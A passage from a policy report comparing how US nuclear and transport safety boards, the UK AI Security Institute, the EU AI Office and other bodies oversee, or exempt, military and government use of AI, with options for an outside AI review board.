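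Since 2023 the board has required annual reports on tritium safety, so the rejection did not end its scrutiny. The department missed the report due in April 2026.

### The fight over access

The Energy Department has twice tried to restrict what the board can see. A May 2018 order put some facilities off limits and let staff speak to the board only after headquarters told them what to say, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 14*. GAO later found that parts of the order conflicted with the statute, and Congress strengthened the law in December 2019. In 2022 the department agreed to refuse access only in limited cases, such as when a visitor lacked a security clearance, according to Exchange Monitor.

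The law now requires the Energy Secretary to give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The secretary may withhold information only from a person who lacks the right clearance or does not need it for their duties. Yet in March 2026 two senior officials told staff that the secretary could also refuse access if the board lacked jurisdiction, and could decide whether it did independently of the board. In a letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright the following month, the board objected that the law gives him no such authority (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

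By July the department had explicitly refused eight requests, and the board told Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history. The refusals in the July report by the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) included:

- regular calls in which officials discuss safety problems across the weapons sites
- full versions of reports from the Nevada test site, which the department supplied only with redactions
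- schedules for hazardous plutonium experiments
- technical reviews behind exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules

The board also had to give up a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. The weapons agency had stopped cooperating while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. That may be arguable because weapon safety is excluded, but the department got the delay it wanted without having to show that the review was outside the board's jurisdiction. In late November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the Nevada dispute was continuing.

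The Department of Energy did cooperate in the 2025 fiscal year, answering 181 requests with more than 3,000 documents. But that year ended in September 2025, and the board says the number of unanswered requests has grown since October. The department has also said that some of the material concerns unfinished internal decisions or facilities outside the board's remit. Officials do need some privacy to discuss drafts, but if the department alone decides which pages are irrelevant, the board cannot check that decision without seeing them.

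Vacancies have made the board easier to ignore. It lost its quorum of three in January 2025 and has had only one member, Patricia Lee, since that October (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). After a year without a quorum, it cannot issue the formal recommendations that the secretary must answer. Some department officials have cited the missing quorum as a reason not to respond to other requests, although the board says the duty to cooperate still applies. A subpoena might not help, because the clause for enforcing one applies to a "person", a term that probably excludes the department under the *Return Mail* presumption.

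### Aircraft accidents and reactor licences

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civilian transport accidents and recommends changes. Its authority does not cover accidents that involve only aircraft operated by the armed forces or an intelligence agency (49 U.S.C. 1131 and 1132). When an accident involves both military and civilian aircraft, the NTSB investigates with military participation. This is why it led the inquiry into the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people.

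The armed services investigate their own crashes, usually with a safety inquiry, in which witnesses can speak in confidence, and a separate accident investigation, whose report they can publish. For the most serious accidents, federal law (10 U.S.C. 2255) requires most voting members of the accident board to come from outside the chain of command of the unit involved. Confidentiality probably helps investigators find the cause, but it keeps some evidence from the public.

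Congress could draw a similar line for AI. An outside board would investigate if a military AI agent shut down a civilian power grid, while the service would handle an error such as sending a military convoy to the wrong base. This would keep outsiders away from most combat operations while protecting civilians at home. Unlike an aircraft crash, however, a surveillance model's misidentification of someone may go unnoticed. The agencies would need a duty to report such errors, or the outside board would have little to investigate.

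The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a stronger power than either safety board, because a company needs its licence to operate a commercial reactor. Congress has kept that power away from weapons work. A provision in the Department of Energy's *Division D—Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* (2022) bars the government from spending money to have the commission license the department's defence facilities.

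The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authority over a government facility can depend on what the facility produces. The commission had authority over a planned plant at Savannah River that would have turned surplus weapons plutonium into fuel for commercial reactors. The Energy Department cancelled the plant in 2018. An AI licensing law could similarly cover a model once a company offered it to the public, and exempt versions for classified networks. That rule would be easy to understand, but it would exempt a military version even if it were more dangerous than the public one.

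A civilian regulator can still use evidence from government programmes outside its authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to reuse test data from the Energy and Defense departments when it licenses civilian reactors. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised senators in May that there would be no "rubber-stamping", but according to FedScoop he did not directly explain how the commission would check that the data were valid. An AI regulator could save months by accepting the NSA's test results, but it would have the same difficulty checking them, and the classified tests might be impossible to repeat outside the agency.

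### What Congress would have to choose

A veto would stop an agency from ignoring a serious finding. It would also make the board partly responsible for military failures caused by delay, and would give agencies a reason to hide models from it. A board that only gives advice avoids those problems but may achieve nothing, as with the tritium plants. Congress could instead require an agency head to answer the board's findings in writing before deploying a model, with a short waiver for urgent operations. Deployments would then have to wait for a signature, and a busy secretary might sign the staff's draft reply without scrutinizing it.

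Three or four board members, with their own technical staff, could form a subpanel for classified systems, so the others would not need clearance for every secret programme. This would limit leaks and make better use of scarce experts. But the other members would have to vote on findings they could not read, or leave the decision to colleagues who work closely with the agencies and may come to share the agencies' outlook. An agency could also weaken the subpanel by delaying clearances. The Energy Secretary decides on access for the nuclear board, which oversees the Secretary's own department. An AI law would do better to give that job to an official outside the agency under review.

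The subpanel could give Congress details in classified annexes while the board published a summary for everyone else. The summary could at least include how many models the board had examined and how many recommendations each agency had rejected. Keeping it informative would be hard, because agencies generally control what they classify. Even routine nuclear safety reports can be withheld. As of July, the nuclear board had stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with the Energy Department on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

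The classified reports would have to go to both the intelligence and armed services committees, since neither pair oversees all the relevant programmes. These committees can change a law or cut a budget, and Congress acted on the nuclear board's access in 2019. But they can also do nothing, and members who learn something alarming from a classified annex may be unable to tell voters. Preparing the reports would also take time from people who could otherwise be testing models.

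The Pentagon would most readily accept a board that reviewed the model but not the operation it was used in. The board could examine retraining, safeguards and test results, and leave targeting to commanders and military lawyers. But it would miss dangers that come from how officers use a model's results. It could learn about some of these by asking for error rates and how often staff overrule the model, without judging any particular strike.

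The board and agencies would also disagree about where the model ends and the operation begins. An agency could claim that the instructions it gives a model, or the confidence score at which it treats an object as a target, belong to the operation. The Pantex dispute shows how easily a department can use such a claim to stop a review. Congress could let a judge with access to classified information settle these disputes quickly, and require the agency to cooperate in the meantime, but this would involve courts in military work more than many judges would like. Congress could also let board members stay until their successors arrive, although that might keep an ineffective member in office for years.

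### Why software is different

An AI model is harder to keep track of than a weapons plant, which stays in one place where a resident inspector can walk around it. An agency can copy a model to hundreds of machines, retrain some of the copies and connect each one to different data. A board would need an up-to-date register of versions to know what it was overseeing. That register would be valuable to a foreign spy because it would show where the most important systems were.

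The nuclear board's procedure would also be far too slow. Using the ordinary limits for a recommendation that the secretary accepts, the time until a plan is due is:

30 days for the draft + 45 days for the response + 90 days for the plan = 165 days

If a developer supplied a new version every two months, the agency could replace the model twice before the plan for fixing the first version was due. An AI board would need standard tests that agencies could run on every update, and could save its own staff for major changes. But a small update can remove an important safeguard, so the board would have to check some minor changes too.

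Unlike investigators studying aircraft wreckage, AI investigators could rerun the system many times to look for the error, if the agency had kept the exact model, its instructions and the data it received. The answers might differ between runs. The stored records could also include sensitive information about people who had done nothing wrong. Once investigators found a flaw, an update could correct thousands of connected copies within hours, though copies on closed networks might keep the flaw for months.

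Nuclear engineers also have established ways to measure radiation doses, though they can still disagree about what protection is adequate, as in the tritium dispute. AI testers agree much less on what to measure. Attackers also keep looking for ways around a model's safeguards, so a model that passed its tests in March could be unsafe in June even if no one had changed it. A board would therefore have to keep retesting models it had approved.

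## How do other governments draw the line?

Britain, the European Union and Australia all leave military AI largely to their defence ministries, but by different legal routes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no binding powers, so it never needed an exemption for defence. The EU gave its AI Office considerable power over developers, but its AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

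### Britain's testing institute

The government created AISI in November 2023 as a unit inside a department, without a statute, so ministers can change its name, purpose and location without asking Parliament, and they have changed all three. In February 2025 they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

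In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which also took charge of getting the civil service to adopt AI. That job gives the Cabinet Office some reason to prefer reassuring test results, although the move also brings AISI closer to the prime minister.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, far more than CAISI, its US counterpart. It had tested over 30 models by April 2026, when a minister described its role as building evidence to inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

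In July 2025, an MP asked about statutory powers for AISI, and the minister did not promise any (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A question in the House of Lords that October about binding regulatory functions got a similar answer, according to Parallel Parliament. Both ministers said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. Under this approach, the data protection regulator, for example, would deal with a benefits agency that misused claimants' records, regardless of AISI's view of the model.

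Parliament has limited influence over AISI itself. Byrne (2026), who chairs a House of Commons committee, complained to AISI's director in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that a request to meet the committee had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

### Access that another government can interrupt

AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, nearly all of them American. By June 2026 it was one of a few organisations that had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, according to a minister's statement in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, no organisation outside the United States had access.

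Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep three new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI kept some access and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident this would continue, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

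A British law requiring access would only partly solve this problem. It could make a company submit a model before selling it in Britain, but the company could delay its launch there. American export controls might also forbid the company from handing the model over, in which case it could not obey both governments.

Narayan also announced plans to strengthen a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. The changes would help the government identify and review serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Even the duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services, who are the likely victims of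 those incidents, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

### AISI's work with defence and intelligence bodies

AISI works closely with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research organisation. Kyle said the purpose was to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI", such as whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. All four organisations are partners in a laboratory for AI security research, according to Brian Sims of Security Matters magazine. Adam Beaumont, one of AISI's interim directors, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer.

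In the defence partnership Kyle described, defence scientists help AISI judge what a company's model can do, much as American defence agencies did for Commerce in the TRAINS taskforce. This does not make AISI a supplier or supervisor of military AI. Critics interpreted the partnership more broadly, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described it as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence and national security.

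The government has not published any instruction for AISI to examine AI that the armed forces use, and the ministry's public rules on AI never mention the institute. AISI may well advise the ministry informally, but that is not oversight, since the ministry can decide whether to request the advice, follow it or disclose it. Outsiders would have trouble finding out about any such advice because the ministry does not routinely comment on its AI projects, as a minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Warfare* (2026).

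### How the Ministry of Defence checks itself

The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its main rules for AI in a 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). The rules cover AI that identifies objects in surveillance images, supports command decisions or handles personnel work. They exclude common office tools when the material those tools produce carries low risk.

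Suppose a military headquarters wants an American frontier model to suggest plans for operations. The project team must assess the ethical risks at the outset and rate their likelihood and impact. The rating determines who has to approve the project:

- For a minor or moderate risk, the part of the ministry running the project can approve it.
- A major risk goes to a senior committee for the whole ministry.
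- A critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers.

The rating depends on "residual" risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. A team that overestimates its safeguards could therefore send a dangerous project to a less senior official.

Each major part of the ministry also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Since the model in this example is foreign, that officer or a delegate would have to make sure it meets British policy. The ministry would have to keep monitoring the model's performance and stop using it if it was causing severe harm. These rules are sensible and in one respect stricter than the American approach to general-purpose models, because they require risk ratings and named approvers for everything from personnel software to weapons.

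The rules are weaker on independence. The directive recommends, but does not require, an independent ethics check for projects with significant ethical risks. All the listed approvers below the ministers work for the ministry.

The ministry also described the directive as an "aiming point", because many of the tools staff need to follow it did not exist in 2024. Some of those gaps remain. According to a summary by Pulse Augur, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow concluded in a June 2026 paper that putting the directive into practice would take better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

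Outsiders advise the ministry through its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. At its eleventh meeting, in December 2025, the members included academics, an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a founder of Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The attendance list includes nobody from AISI.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record a concern that AI tools used early in military planning can have an "invisible" influence on later decisions about targets, which a review of the targeting software alone could miss. The panel had last met ten months earlier, and members asked to meet more often. The panel can challenge the ministry's policy, but it cannot inspect a system or delay its use.

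### The EU's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

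Unlike AISI, the AI Office does not depend on a developer's goodwill. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules, and through the office it can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, with access that can include source code
- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model
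- impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

A company with €20 billion in turnover would face a maximum fine of €600 million. But developers do not need the office's permission to release a model, so the office may have to act after a dangerous one is on sale.

Two other bodies support the office. A scientific panel of independent experts can send it a formal alert about a model that seems to pose a specific risk across the EU. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities apply the Act consistently. The office must consult the board before evaluating a model. Neither body can give orders to developers.

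### The EU's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security. The full text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*.

*Recital 24* of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives two reasons for exempting military AI: the EU treaties make national security each member state's sole responsibility, and international law is a more suitable framework for AI in war. A recital is an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but cannot override it. These reasons explain why the EU should not regulate a national army's AI, but not why a member state could not set up its own outside reviewer.

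The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion considerably. A company that sells the same system to armies and hospitals must follow the Act, although an army using the system for military purposes need not.

The exclusion refers to AI "systems", while the AI Office mainly supervises the general-purpose models inside them. The office can therefore examine a model that a developer sells publicly in the EU, even if armies buy it too. A version made only for an army is a harder case. The office could try to claim authority over it because the wording of the exclusion doesn't mention models, but a government would reply that its powers over national security come first, and it would probably win.

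### A military system that the police borrow

Suppose a company builds software that identifies people in drone footage and sells it only to an army, which begins using it in January 2028. The AI Act does not apply, so no EU or national AI regulator can inspect the system.

In June the national police borrow the software to look for suspects in recorded footage of a riot. Law enforcement is not an excluded purpose, so the Act now covers the police's use, even though the software has not changed. Under the recital, the organisation that uses the software for the new purpose, here the police, should ensure that it complies.

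That could take a lot of work, because the Act treats this kind of biometric identification as high-risk, so the software needs technical documentation, accuracy tests, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. The army had no reason under the Act to ask for any of these. The police would also have to assess the effect on people's rights. To look for a particular suspect, they would generally need authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an authority whose decisions a court can review.

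The country's data protection authority, not the AI Office, would normally be the regulator in charge. It could examine how the police use the software, but not how the army uses it abroad.

High-risk duties of this kind start on 2 December 2027, according to *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, a guide from Modulos, which sells compliance software. If the police had borrowed the software in 2026, they would have had to follow data protection law but not these duties. Stricter rules on real-time facial recognition already apply. Police may use it in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval beforehand.

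If the domestic intelligence service searched the same footage for members of a terrorist group, it would say it was protecting national security, so the Act would not apply. The police's counterterrorism unit might say the same of its own search, but its work could also count as public security, which the Act covers. According to a legal analysis in Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and the exclusion for national security may conflict with earlier rulings by the EU's highest court.

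In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, at least when it makes telephone and internet companies retain or hand over customers' data. A similar ruling on the AI Act could bring some surveillance systems back within its scope. Until then, an agency can classify its own system as a national security one unless someone sues, and the people it films may never learn that they have grounds to do so.

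### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it that day. The convention requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, mainly when public authorities use it.

The Council of Europe's AI convention does not cover defence, which the Council's 1949 founding statute excludes from all its work. Countries "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security, but they may choose to. Those that don't must still respect international human rights law and their own democratic institutions.

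An intelligence agency would therefore still have legal obligations when using AI to search private messages, but the convention would not require its government to let an outside body check whether the agency meets them. Even for civilian AI, the convention relies on each country's own oversight. Its parties report to a joint conference, which can discuss problems and make recommendations but has no inspectors.

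### Australia and Canada

Both countries belong to an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that AISI coordinates, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The network develops the science of testing and does not inspect any country's military.

Australia draws the line by organisation. The Digital Transformation Agency's policy for responsible use of AI in government exempts the whole defence portfolio and the national intelligence community. A payroll tool in the defence department is therefore outside the policy, whereas in the United States the same tool would usually follow the civilian rules. The Australian approach is easier to apply, but it exempts a lot of office work that has little to do with fighting. The Australian Department of Defence has its own rules, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026),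 which cover every stage of a system's life.

Canada has gone further than the others in letting outsiders examine secret work. Since 2019, its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency has been able to review any national security or intelligence activity in the federal government, including in the defence department. It can see almost any record except cabinet secrets. Canada's AI institute mainly does research and has no part in these reviews.

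If a Canadian intelligence agency used a frontier model to choose people for surveillance, the review agency could examine how it did so, but could only make recommendations. The review agency would also need to find or borrow people who understand the model. Its mandate would not cover military operations without an intelligence element.

None of these governments gives its frontier AI body authority over defence use.

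| Body | Legal powers | Coverage of defence | Source of the exclusion or limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; developers give access voluntarily | Assesses models with defence scientists, but has no published authority over military use | No statute gives it powers over departments |
| EU AI Office | Can evaluate models and require changes or withdrawal; the Commission can impose fines | Can examine a public model that armies also buy, but not their military systems | Article 2(3) of the AI Act |
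| Conference of parties to the Council of Europe convention | Can discuss countries' reports and make recommendations | None | Article 3 of the convention |
| Australia's Digital Transformation Agency | Runs the AI policy for civilian agencies | None | Exemption in the policy itself |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (not an AI body) | Can see secret records and make recommendations | Covers the defence department's security and intelligence work | Its founding act limits it to security and intelligence activities |
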